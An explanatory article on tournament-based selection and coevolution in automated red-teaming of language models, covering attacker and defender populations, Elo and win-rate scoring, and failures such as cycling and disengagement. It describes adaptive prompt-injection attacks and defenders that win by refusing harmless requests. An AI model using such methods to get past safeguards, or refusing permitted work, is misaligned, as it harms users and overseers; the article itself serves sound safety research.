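# Tournament-based selection and overfitting to opponent pools in automated red-teaming

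## What is tournament-based selection in automated red-teaming?

Tournament-based selection is a method for improving both attacks on AI systems and defenses against those attacks by playing the two against each other and keeping the candidates that score best. It combines two older practices, red-teaming and evolutionary computation. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does, and in automated red-teaming a program, usually a large language model, writes the attacks. Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that keep a set of candidate solutions, discard the poor ones and make new candidates from the good ones. Tournament-based selection normally uses two such sets, or populations, one of attackers and one of defenders.

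A match needs an attacker, a defender and a judge. The attacker tries to cause a failure, such as getting a coding assistant to write insecure code. The defender tries to prevent this, and may be the assistant itself or a separate guard that screens its messages. The judge decides who won, and can be a program, a trained classifier, another language model or a panel of people.

### What counts as a win

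Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform for such matches. In each round, the attacker writes a message, and the defender blocks it, rewrites it or lets it through. A target model answers, the defender may filter that answer, and a language model grades the exchange. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of rounds in which the attacker reached its declared goal, so a low ASR is good for the defender.

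A high defense rate may not be due to the defender. In one thirty-round run, Shen and colleagues tested a deliberately minimal defense that blocked nothing, but its defense rate was still perfect because the target model refused all thirty attacks on its own. They now also report a rate that counts only the rounds that the defense itself blocked or filtered.

A defender can also win every match by refusing every request, including harmless ones. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon dealt with this in a contest between five university teams building attackers and five building safe coding assistants. Amazon cut a defender's score sharply when its usefulness on ordinary tasks fell. It also cut an attacker's score when its successful attacks were too similar, to keep teams from repeating one trick. A code analyzer looked for vulnerable code, three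 security experts voted on the conversations it had not flagged, and an attacker could earn at most one point per conversation.

### Why the opponents adapt

Most safety tests still run a fixed list of attack prompts once against a fixed model. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, object that real attackers keep changing a failed prompt until something works, and that a defender that has faced only earlier attacks is unprepared for the new ones. Their position paper reports no experiments on language models.

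*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive attack, which is revised based on how the defense responds. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defenses that had seemed strongest against fixed attacks.

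Only the attacker changes in that experiment, and the defenses stay fixed. It is therefore good evidence against relying on fixed lists, but little evidence about whether both sides should evolve. In coevolution, both sides change, and each side's fitness (the number that decides which candidates survive) depends on the other side. Raj and Deb favor coevolution because, they argue, a defender trained only against the best current attack can fit that one attack and stay fragile against others, and an attacker trained against a single defense has the same problem. They therefore prefer to score each candidate against the whole opposing population.

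### One generation, step by step

The general procedure is older than its use on language models. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, set it out for simulated network attacks and defenses. One generation goes roughly like this:

1. Pair attackers with defenders. Each candidate can meet one opponent, all of them, or some number in between. With 20 candidates on each side, one-against-one pairing takes 20 matches and all-against-all takes 400. The cheap schedule is a poor measure, since a candidate's fate hangs on a single draw.
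2. Play the matches and let the judge decide each one.
3. Turn the results into fitness. The usual choice is the mean, but the best, worst or median result will also do, and the choice matters. An attacker that always beats one defender and never beats the other three has a mean of 0.25, a best of 1 and a worst of 0.
4. Remove the weakest candidates.
5. Refill the empty places by copying survivors, by mutating them (making small random changes) or by combining two of them, which the field calls crossover.
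6. Repeat, often with the sides taking turns.

In the version O'Reilly and colleagues published, new attackers face the current defenders, and the best new attacker replaces the worst existing one if it scores better. The algorithm then repeats these steps for the defenders, using the updated attackers as opponents.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to "mutate" a language model, although it studies reasoning practice, not red-teaming. Four "teacher" models write programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. A teacher's reward is the share of its student's attempts that fail, or zero if every attempt fails, so that impossible problems are not rewarded. Each model is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a large shared model whose own weights stay fixed. Because adapters are small, the system can produce a new one in seconds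 by perturbing one parent's weights or merging the weights of two. Every ten training steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each population (one teacher and one student) with children of the top-rated members. Between replacements, all the adapters continue to train in the ordinary way.

Raj and Deb take their scheme from military wargames, where a simulated match takes almost no compute. A match between language models takes at least one model call and often many, which makes the design hard to copy in full. Raj and Deb expect that testers will have to sample opponents or estimate some results without playing the matches.

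### Two meanings of "tournament"

In the everyday sense, a tournament is a schedule of matches that produces a ranking, as in Amazon's contest. Each of the five attackers met each of the five defenders, which made 25 pairings of 200 conversations each. Amazon ranked attackers and defenders separately, by each team's average success across its five opponents after adjustments for usefulness and variety.

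In evolutionary computation, "tournament selection" is a way of choosing parents. The algorithm draws a few candidates at random from one population, keeps the fittest, and repeats until it has enough parents. It compares fitness scores the candidates already have, so they don't play each other at this step.

Drawing more candidates for each tournament makes selection harsher. With draws of two, a candidate from the weaker half of the population becomes a parent only if both draws land in that half, which happens a quarter of the time. With draws of four, the chance is one in sixteen. Without mutation to restore variety, selection by pairs therefore shrinks the weaker half's share from 1/2 to 1/4 in one generation and to 1/16 in the next. Goldberg and Deb showed in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* that drawing pairs gives the same expected result as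 linear ranking, which sorts the whole population and assigns copies by rank.

All this assumes that the fitness scores are accurate. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modelled selection with noisy scores and could predict how fast a population converges from the number of candidates in each tournament and the amount of noise. A judge that sometimes misgrades conversations adds this kind of noise. Their test problem was counting the ones in a string of bits, so the general lesson applies to red-teaming better than any specific figure would.

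A system can use one kind of tournament without the other. For example, PopuLoRA runs matches, rates the players and drops the bottom quarter, but doesn't use a random draw to choose which players to drop.

### Win rate and Elo

The simplest score for a player is its win rate:

Win rate = matches won ÷ matches played

A candidate's success rate is meaningful only if the report also states the opponent pool, which is the set of opponents the candidate faced. If the candidate plays many matches against each opponent, testers can calculate a success rate for each one and average them. For example, an attacker that succeeds in 30 of 200 conversations with one defender and 90 of 200 with another has rates of 0.15 and 0.45, and an average of 0.30.

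A win rate gives the same credit for beating a weak opponent as for beating a strong one. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, tries to correct for that. Every player carries a single number. Before a match between A and B, the gap between their numbers gives a prediction:

Predicted score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

After the match, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

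New rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − predicted score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. If K = 32 and a player rated 1200 meets one rated 1400, the 200-point gap gives 10^0.5, or about 3.16, so the weaker player's predicted score is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. If the weaker player wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while its opponent drops to 1376. If it loses, as predicted, it drops by only about 8 points.

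Each Elo update uses the players' current ratings, so the order of the matches affects the outcome. For this reason, *CATArena* (2025), a tournament benchmark for coding agents, ranks by average win rate. In a 100-game poker tournament among six of its players, the Elo ratings fluctuated while the win rates stabilized.

Ratings become a means of selection when they determine which candidates survive or reproduce. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), which evolves the instructions given to a language model, reserves some places in the next generation for the top-rated new prompts and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts, new or old. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) chooses parents at random, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be picked and low-rated ones still having some chance.

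### Training, search and evaluation

The same matches can be used for training, search or evaluation. Training changes the models' weights. Search changes the prompts or programs around the models without changing the weights. For example, *AEGIS* (2025) keeps a short list of the attack prompts that work best against the current best defense. Evaluation ranks systems that stay fixed during the matches. ACEA is mainly for evaluation, though it has an optional mode that passes hints from one round to the next.

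Selection by Elo rating is still more common outside red-teaming than in it. Besides the two systems just described, *RoboPhD* (2026) evolves database-query agents using the standard Elo formula with K = 32. In all three systems, the rivals are of one kind, and a match compares how well two of them did the same task. These systems show that Elo can guide an evolutionary search, but they don't show that it can guide two populations that are each trying to defeat the other. Creus Castanyer and colleagues come closer with their teachers and students, which they rate with TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The main example in red-teaming is PRPO, from *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which uses Elo results to help decide which attackers and defenders to replace.

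Most current systems that train attackers and defenders together don't use ratings. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. Training changes a losing attacker instead of replacing it with a copy of a winner. Each side still learns from whatever opponents it meets, so it can still overfit to them.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one such round. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all. The current defender answers them, and a classifier scores each attack 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then favors the attacks that succeeded over those that failed on the same request. The attacker repeats this process once with new attacks. If at least four attacks succeeded, the defender then trains to prefer a short refusal to the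 harmful answer it gave, and also trains on harmless requests so that it keeps answering them.

Other systems arrange the training differently. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) trains a separate attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns, and uses a guard model as judge. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains the two models at the same time and has its judge pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker alone against a frozen defender, then alternates between training the two. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) trains one attacker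 against many defenders that are also learning.

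## What do an Elo rating and a win rate measure when the opponents keep changing?

A win rate and an Elo rating both measure a player against the opponents it has faced. When those opponents change, either number can change even if the player stays the same.

For example, an attacker and a defender might both be rated 1200 and each win half of their matches. The defender's developers then retrain it to refuse fewer harmless requests, which also makes it easier to attack. The attacker's win rate rises from 50% to 70%, although the attacker itself has not changed. The two Elo ratings move apart until the gap between them predicts the new win rate. That gap is 147 points, so the attacker ends near 1274 and the defender near 1126. The same numbers could have resulted if the attacker had improved and the defender had not changed. If both had improved equally, the win rate and both ratings would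 have stayed the same.

*Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (Holý and Černý, 2026) also shows that the Elo rating changes from a match sum to zero, so the average rating in a closed group stays the same however much everyone improves. An evolving population isn't closed, because members leave and new ones join. If a defender rated 1100 leaves and its replacement starts at 1200, the pool's total rises by 100 points without a match, and attackers can gain those points by beating the replacement.

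One way to avoid this problem is to score all competitors against the same opponents. In *CATArena*, coding agents rewrite their game-playing programs over several rounds, and each program's overall score comes from matches against every agent's programs from every round. A program from round 1 therefore faces almost the same pool as one from round 4. But the full pool exists only after the run ends, so this score can't be used to choose which programs survive during the run.

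### One number per player

Elo's prediction formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a single strength and assumes that the odds of a match depend only on the difference between the two players' strengths. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Under this model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the order of the three players is still clear, but no set of three ratings fits all the results.

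The Elo model fails more badly when results are intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat another program, Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. The same paper proposes multidimensional Elo, which adds extra numbers to each player's rating to capture such cycles. With two extra numbers per player, it predicted all three winners.

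In red-teaming, attackers play only against defenders, so Elo predicts each result from the attacker's rating minus the defender's. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, whereas adding them only to the attackers' ratings changes all of them. A rating of 1500 therefore means nothing by itself, and an attacker rated 1500 in one run may be weaker than one rated 1400 in another. Comparing ratings across two runs requires some shared players, or at least a chain of matches that connects the runs.

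The two-sided model also assumes that if attacker A has twice attacker B's odds of beating one defender, A has twice B's odds against every other defender. It therefore cannot represent specialists, such as an attacker that does well against guards that filter messages and badly against models trained to refuse.

### Three attackers, three defenders and a copy

The table below gives each attacker's chance of beating each defender in a made-up example. The last column gives the attacker's average over a pool that contains defender X twice.

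| Attacker | X | Y | Z | Average | Average with X twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each attacker is a specialist, and selection on a table like this can cycle. If every attacker plays every defender equally often, every player averages 0.5, so all six settle at the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts 0.5 for every match, which is right for three of the nine pairings and off by 0.4 for the other six.

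Adding a second copy of X changes the attackers' scores, even though the attackers stay the same and the pool gains no new kind of defender. X, the defender A beats most often, now accounts for two of A's four matchups, so A's average rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.60. B's average drops to 0.40. In the long run, A's Elo rating settles about 70 points above C's, and B's about 70 points below. An algorithm that removes the lowest-rated attacker would now remove B, the only attacker that reliably beats Y.

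Balduzzi and colleagues raised this problem in general form: an agent's Elo rating rises when somebody adds copies of an agent it beats. They warned that this could mislead training methods that use Elo to decide which members of a population to keep. An evolutionary algorithm itself fills empty places with copies of the survivors, and a mutated child that behaves almost exactly like its parent has nearly the same effect as a copy. This argument rests on arithmetic, though, and the size of the distortion in a real red-teaming run would depend on how specialized the attackers are.

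If X stands for a model that half of all users rely on, counting it twice is appropriate, and 0.60 is a fair score for A. But evolution sets the number of copies of a defender for reasons unrelated to how common that defender is in the world.

### Who meets whom

Copies change an attacker's schedule, and so does any rule that pairs some players more often than others. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that whenever the results don't fit a single rating per player, at least two schedules give the same players different long-run ratings. Because the theorem concerns long-run values, playing more matches doesn't remove the difference.

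*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players and no cycles. Player 2 has a 60% chance of beating player 3 and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, so it should rank higher. But the schedule never pairs the two. Player 3 meets only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 meets player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time, and the strongest player, to whom it nearly always loses. Elo rates player 3 above player 2 by the equivalent of about 640 points. In a simulation of 10,000 matches, the two players' confidence intervals were far apart, so a tester who checked them would have been confident in the wrong ranking.

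Skewed schedules are normal. In the real chess data that Tang and colleagues examined, opponents' ratings had a correlation of 0.40, because strong players mostly meet strong players. Pairing players of similar strength makes each match more informative. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena where people judge two computer-using agents on the same task, and its matchmaker prioritizes pairs whose result is uncertain. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a match is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match with a 90% favorite, so the even match provides almost three times as much information.

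Choosing matches this way makes the ratings more precise, but if the rating model doesn't hold, they partly reflect which matches the arena chose. Since a red-teaming population should contain specialists, random or complete schedules look safer there, even though they waste some matches on pairings with predictable results.

### How well Elo works when its model is wrong

Elo can still be useful. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight sets of real results, from chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, professional tennis, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. To check first whether the Bradley-Terry model fits, they split each dataset in half, used one half to compute extra features of the players, and tested whether those features improved predictions on the other half. If the model were true, the extra features shouldn't have helped.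 In all eight datasets, they improved predictions by an amount that chance would produce less than about once in a thousand times.

The second test was to predict each match from the ones before it. It compared three systems that give each player a single skill number (Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill) with multidimensional Elo and a table of past win rates for each pair of players. A coin flip scores 0.693 on the error measure, and lower is better. In StarCraft, Elo scored 0.571, multidimensional Elo 0.583 and the table 0.675. In tennis, they scored 0.624, 0.637 and 0.682. One of the single-number systems had the lowest error in seven of the eight datasets, although in Chatbot Arena all the scores were within 0.002 of each other. The exception was Hearthstone, where multidimensional Elo had the lowest error, at 0.685 against Elo's 0.690.

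The reason is the amount of data. With 100 players, Elo has 100 ratings to estimate, while the table of pairs has 4,950 entries. The StarCraft players averaged about 39 matches each, far too few to fill in such a table, while the 27 Hearthstone decks averaged more than 4,600. Tang and colleagues found that the richer systems typically needed around a thousand matches per player before their flexibility improved predictions. Matches between language models are expensive, so most red-teaming runs will have sparse data, and a wrong but simple model will predict better than a flexible one.

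However, a rating that predicts well on average can still lead to bad selection. In the three-by-three example, Elo's predictions are the best that any single-number rating can give, but they don't show that only B handles Y. The study's datasets also come from games with one population in which any player can face any other, so applying the result to attackers and defenders is an inference.

Tang and colleagues also prove that when matchmaking is uniform, Elo and average win rate rank the players in the same order, given enough data. Ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all players face the same mix of opponents, the predicted number depends only on the player's own rating and rises with it, so more wins must mean a higher rating. The same reasoning works in the two-sided case if every attacker plays every defender equally often.

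### Match order, and fitting all the results at once

Match order affects the usual Elo rating because the latest matches count most. Suppose two players rated 1200 meet twice with K = 32, and each wins once. The player who wins first and then loses finishes at 1198.5, and the other at 1201.5. The gap is trivial after two matches but grows over a long streak. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) notes that language models are especially exposed to this problem. Their matches have no natural order like that of a chess season, since they can all run in parallel and be entered in any order.

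In CATArena's poker tournament, the Elo ratings fluctuated while the win rates settled, at least partly because of how the two scores are calculated. After 100 games, one more result can shift a cumulative win rate by at most about 0.01, so the curve flattens whether or not it has reached the right value. Elo with a fixed K responds as strongly to the hundredth game as to the first. The paper plots both scores but doesn't measure their volatility or test which better predicts new games. It does show that the last Elo rating in a short tournament is a poor basis for choosing which players to remove.

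A tester can keep the Elo scale and remove the effect of match order by finding the set of ratings that best fits all the results together, instead of updating after every match. Kovuru and Jannu's design uses both methods. The running update takes milliseconds and gives judges immediate feedback, and a full refit at regular intervals produces the official leaderboard. In their simulation with five agents, the ratings from both methods followed the same trend, but the running ratings fluctuated more.

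Refitting also helps when testers discover that the judge has been misgrading one type of conversation. They can delete those matches and fit again, whereas a running rating already includes their effects. Refits do need a small correction for an attacker that has won every match, because its best-fitting rating is infinite. Kovuru and Jannu keep such ratings finite by adding a slight pull toward the starting value.

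Neither method removes ordinary chance. For two players who meet only each other, Kovuru and Jannu calculate that the 95% margin of error on the gap between their ratings is at least 681 ÷ √n points after n matches, or at least 68 points after 100 matches and 22 after 1,000. The 70-point gap that the copy of X opened between attackers A and C is about the size of this margin at 100 matches. An algorithm that drops the lowest-rated player after a few dozen matches is therefore choosing largely by chance.

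Refitting also assumes that each player stayed the same throughout. If training changes a model between matches, the early results describe an earlier version of it. A tester can treat every saved version as a separate player, which leaves fewer matches for each, or use a running rating that gradually gives old matches less weight. Holý and Černý show that Elo-type ratings tend to follow a player's true skill as it changes. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,000 players whose strengths drifted and who met opponents of similar rating. Elo still predicted reasonably well, while multidimensional Elo got much worse. Giving recent matches more weight is useful when players change, provided the rating updates fast enough to keep up.

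### Ratings that copies cannot change

Several groups have looked for scores that stay the same when somebody adds a copy of a player. Multidimensional Elo can represent cycles, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies can still manipulate its ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which replaces the plain average over the pool with a weighted one. The weights come from an imaginary game in which one side picks a mix of attackers and the other picks a mix of defenders. At equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing its own mix. Each attacker's score is its average result against the equilibrium mix of defenders. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

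In the three-by-three example, the equilibrium gives X, Y and Z a weight of one third each. Adding a second X splits X's third into a sixth for each copy, so all three attackers still score 0.50 and are correctly rated as equal.

The choice of weights can change a conclusion. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalyzed results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. Under Nash averaging, the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed to outperform humans because the benchmark included too many games that suited current programs.

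Nash averaging gives all players in the equilibrium mix the same score, so an algorithm that uses it as a fitness score has no reason to prefer one of them over another. The weights can also change sharply after a tiny change in the results, which is a problem when those results come from a noisy judge. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves doubted that such an adversarial method would suit the design of training curricula. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the ranking may depend on just a few tasks, and that repeating a task a tester considers more important doesn't give it extra weight.

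Nash averaging also works only when one side's gain is the other's loss, which is often not the case in red-teaming contests. Amazon's contest, for example, cut a defender's score for being unhelpful without raising the attackers' scores. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to games with any number of players and any scoring. Their method considers joint plans of play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed strategy, and picks the plan where players would lose the most by switching. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero and worse strategies have negative ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the ratings, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can compute them.

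The best evidence that the choice of rating affects what selection produces comes from a simulation in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025). The simulation represented each model as a list of skill levels and each prompt as a list of how much it tests each skill. Each step added a new model, chosen to get the highest rating among those present. When the rating was Elo, the models became steadily more specialized in the skills the initial prompts happened to overrepresent. The narrowing got worse when the simulation also added prompts chosen to best separate the existing models. With ratings based on an equilibrium, the models kept a broad range of skills. The pattern held over 32 trials.

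As in the three-by-three example, a score based on an average rewards improvement against whatever is most common, so specializing in that raises the score fastest. The experiment suggests that selecting on an average over an unbalanced pool can itself cause overfitting to that pool. It doesn't show how attackers and defenders would evolve under each rating, because the simulated models had no opponents trying to defeat them.

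### Which score to select on

Win rate over a full schedule is a better fitness measure than Elo when the players stay fixed during scoring and the testers can run every pairing. It gives the same ranking as Elo, but testers don't have to choose K or account for match order. It also produces a full table of results, where a tester can spot a specialist like B before the algorithm deletes it. Removing duplicate opponents, or giving a group of near-identical ones the weight of a single opponent, deals with the worst effect of copies and is simpler than computing an equilibrium.

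Elo becomes useful when not every attacker has played every defender. Suppose one attacker has faced only strong defenders, rated around 1300, and won 40% of its matches, while another has faced only weak ones, rated around 1100, and won 60%. The second attacker has the higher win rate, but Elo rates the first higher, at about 1230 compared with 1170. This correction is worthwhile when playing every pairing is impractical, as long as other matches connect the two groups of defenders and the pairings are mostly random. For fixed players, refitting the ratings to all results at once is preferable to updating them after each match. Updating after each match is easier to defend if the players are still learning between matches, since old results become less informative about the current player.

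With either score, a run needs some opponents that never change before anyone can say that its attackers or defenders have improved.

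## Why do attackers and defenders go round in circles, forget or stall?

Coevolution can go wrong even with a judge that never makes a mistake, because each side adapts only to the opponents it faces now. Take attackers A, B and C and defenders X, Y and Z from the earlier example. Suppose each side fields one player at a time, and the sides take turns switching to whichever player does best against the current opponent. Attacker A starts against defender X and wins 90% of the time. Then:

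1. The defenders switch to Z, and A's win rate falls to 10%.
2. The attackers switch to C, which beats Z 90% of the time.
3. The defenders switch to Y, which holds C to 10%.
4. The attackers switch to B, which beats Y 90% of the time.
5. The defenders switch to X, which holds B to 10%.
6. The attackers switch back to A, which beats X 90% of the time.

Each switch raised the chance of winning by 80 percentage points for the side that made it, but after six switches the original two players face each other again, with the same odds as before. No switch brought in a better player overall, because all six players win half their matches against the full set of opponents. This is cycling, a return to earlier strategies after a series of changes that each looked like an improvement. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) describes a population like this as one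 that "chases its own tail".

The defenders also get worse against A as they go round the cycle. Z loses to A 10% of the time, Y loses half the time, and X loses 90% of the time. This is forgetting, the loss of the ability to beat an opponent that a player or population used to beat. Selection can't prevent it here, because A is out of play while it happens and no match reveals the loss.

An even shorter cycle is possible if a strategy has a drawback. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) retells a biological example. Offspring that demand extra food become more common until parents evolve to ignore the demands. Demanding then wastes effort, so undemanding offspring become more common, and the cycle can start again. Guards could go through a similar cycle. Screening for one kind of attack usually blocks some harmless requests too. After attackers abandon that attack, a fitness score that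 counts usefulness favors guards without the screen, and the attack starts working again.

In a 1998 study, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved neural networks to control predator and prey robots (described in Casas, 2015, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*). A predator scored 1 for touching the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. The two populations could cycle between strategies that gave a temporary advantage but no long-term improvement.

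### Four failures

O'Reilly and colleagues list four common ways that coevolution fails. These failures often occur together but have different causes. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) links cycling to intransitive results, overspecialization to tasks with several objectives, and disengagement to a built-in advantage for one side.

| Failure | What happens | When it is likely | Example in red-teaming |
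|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | The sides return to earlier strategies | Results are intransitive and each side reacts only to current opponents | Defenders swap one safeguard for another, then need the first one again |
| Forgetting | A player or population can no longer beat an opponent it used to beat | No current opponent tests the old ability | A retrained guard misses an attack that had gone out of use |
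| Overspecialization | A player gets better against some opponents and neglects others | Success takes several skills, but current opponents test only a few | A guard becomes excellent at screening single messages and stays poor at long conversations |
| Disengagement | One side wins or loses nearly every match, so results no longer separate good candidates from bad | One side has a much easier task | Every attack on a newly hardened defender fails, so the attackers have nothing to select on |

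Forgetting can happen without cycling. If an old attack never returns during the run, nobody will notice that the defender has forgotten how to stop it until someone uses it after release. An overspecialized player, by contrast, may never have learned the skill it lacks. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting harder keeps winning, so the players develop power instead of accuracy and stamina, and end up badly equipped to face an all-rounder.

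### Fitness against current opponents and fitness overall

A player's subjective fitness is its result against the opponents it meets, while its objective fitness is its result against all the opponents that matter. The algorithm can select only on subjective fitness. In the six-step cycle, A's subjective fitness drops from 0.9 against X to 0.1 against Z, but its objective fitness stays at 0.5.

In most real tasks nobody knows the objective fitness, so Watson and Pollack invented three "numbers games" in which an observer can see it directly. In the simplest one, each player is a number and the higher number wins. Cartlidge notes that ordinary evolution solves this game trivially if the number is used as the fitness. Coevolution, which uses only the results of matches, can fail at it.

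With two numbers per player, cycles become possible. Suppose the designer wants players with a high total, but a match compares only the number on which the two players are closer. Let P be (2, 9), Q be (6, 8) and R be (3, 6). R beats P on the first number, 3 to 2. Q beats R on the second, 8 to 6, and P beats Q on the second, 9 to 8. If the population always moves to the winner, it goes from P to R to Q and back to P, and the totals run 11, 9, 14, 11. Two of the three apparent improvements lowered the total. Watson and Pollack found that features this simple can cause oscillation and failure without the complexity of a real application.

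Intransitive results may do less harm than this suggests. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, distinguishes a rock-paper-scissors pattern among fixed strategies from a pattern across generations, where each generation beats the one before it but not necessarily the one before that. Richter simulated repeated round-robin tournaments in which ratings decided some matches and chance decided the rest. More chance produced more rock-paper-scissors triangles, but the number of triangles was almost unrelated to how well individual players did. Richter argues that the difference between the ranking by current score and the ranking by overall quality is a better measure of trouble. However, the simulation is weak evidence about evolution because it did not include selection, the process that the triangles could mislead.

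In red-teaming, testers cannot measure objective fitness exactly because nobody can list every attack that matters. They can only estimate it using a broader sample of opponents than the current pool, and two reasonable samples may rank the same defenders differently.

### When one side pulls away

Cartlidge, partly in joint work with Seth Bullock, used the simplest numbers game to study disengagement. Each player is a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and the player with more ones wins. Two populations of 25 evolve against each other, and every player meets five random opponents per generation. To give one population an easier task, Cartlidge biased its mutations so that 75% of them produced a one, compared with 50% in the other population. Mutation alone would take the two populations to about 75 and 50 ones per player.

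In a typical run, selection first drove both populations far above those levels, until every favored player beat every opponent. All the players on each side then had the same score, so parents were chosen at random and both populations slid back toward 75 and 50. One such episode lasted about 250 generations, until chance mutations made the two sides competitive again. When Cartlidge raised the bias to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Larger populations and more opponents per player made disengagement rarer but didn't eliminate it.

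Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that populations change randomly during disengagement, so one that was close to the best possible is likely to get worse.

Cartlidge also ran the unfavored population against opponents generated at random in each generation. Most of them were too strong or too weak to separate the players, but a few were usually close enough, and the population settled at around 60 ones. It reached roughly 90 in an engaged contest but fell to 50 in a disengaged one, so a stalled arms race can be worse than playing random opponents.

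Reinforcement learning can stall for the same reason. If training compares an attacker's successful and failed attacks on the same request, the attacker learns nothing from a request on which every attack fails. A defender can easily cause this by refusing everything, so a penalty for unhelpfulness, like Amazon's, should also help prevent stalling.

### Keeping the contest close

Several remedies for disengagement reduce the reward for winning every match. The mildest, Christopher Rosin's 1997 "phantom parasite", slightly lowers the fitness of any player that beats all its opponents. PopuLoRA has a stricter rule that gives a teacher no reward for a problem its student always fails.

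Cartlidge's own method, reduced virulence, takes its name from parasites that do better by not killing their hosts. It changes the fitness of players in the favored population:

Fitness = 2x ÷ λ − x² ÷ λ²

Here x is a player's score divided by the best score in its population, and λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest when x equals λ. With λ = 1, the best player is the fittest, as usual. With λ = 0.75, a player with three-quarters of the best score gets a fitness of 1, and the best player gets 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best player gets zero.

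In the example runs, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even with the 90% bias. It also worked better than the phantom parasite when one side had a large advantage. But lowering λ weakens selection. In a version of the game where a single population played against itself and so could not disengage, players ended at 99% of the maximum with λ = 1, 95% with λ = 0.75, and 75% with λ = 0.5.

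The right value of λ depends on how lopsided the contest is, which testers rarely know in advance and which can change during a run. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) presents a method that adjusts λ automatically. The method was more efficient than a fixed setting in two harder tasks, designing sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) and navigating mazes.

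Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge propose a method called substitution of the fittest, which needs no tuning. Whenever the gap between the two populations' average scores widens, the weakest players replace the strongest in the leading population, and the strongest replace the weakest in the trailing one. A gap of 0.5 leads to the replacement of about a quarter of each population, while a gap below 0.3 leads to almost no replacement.

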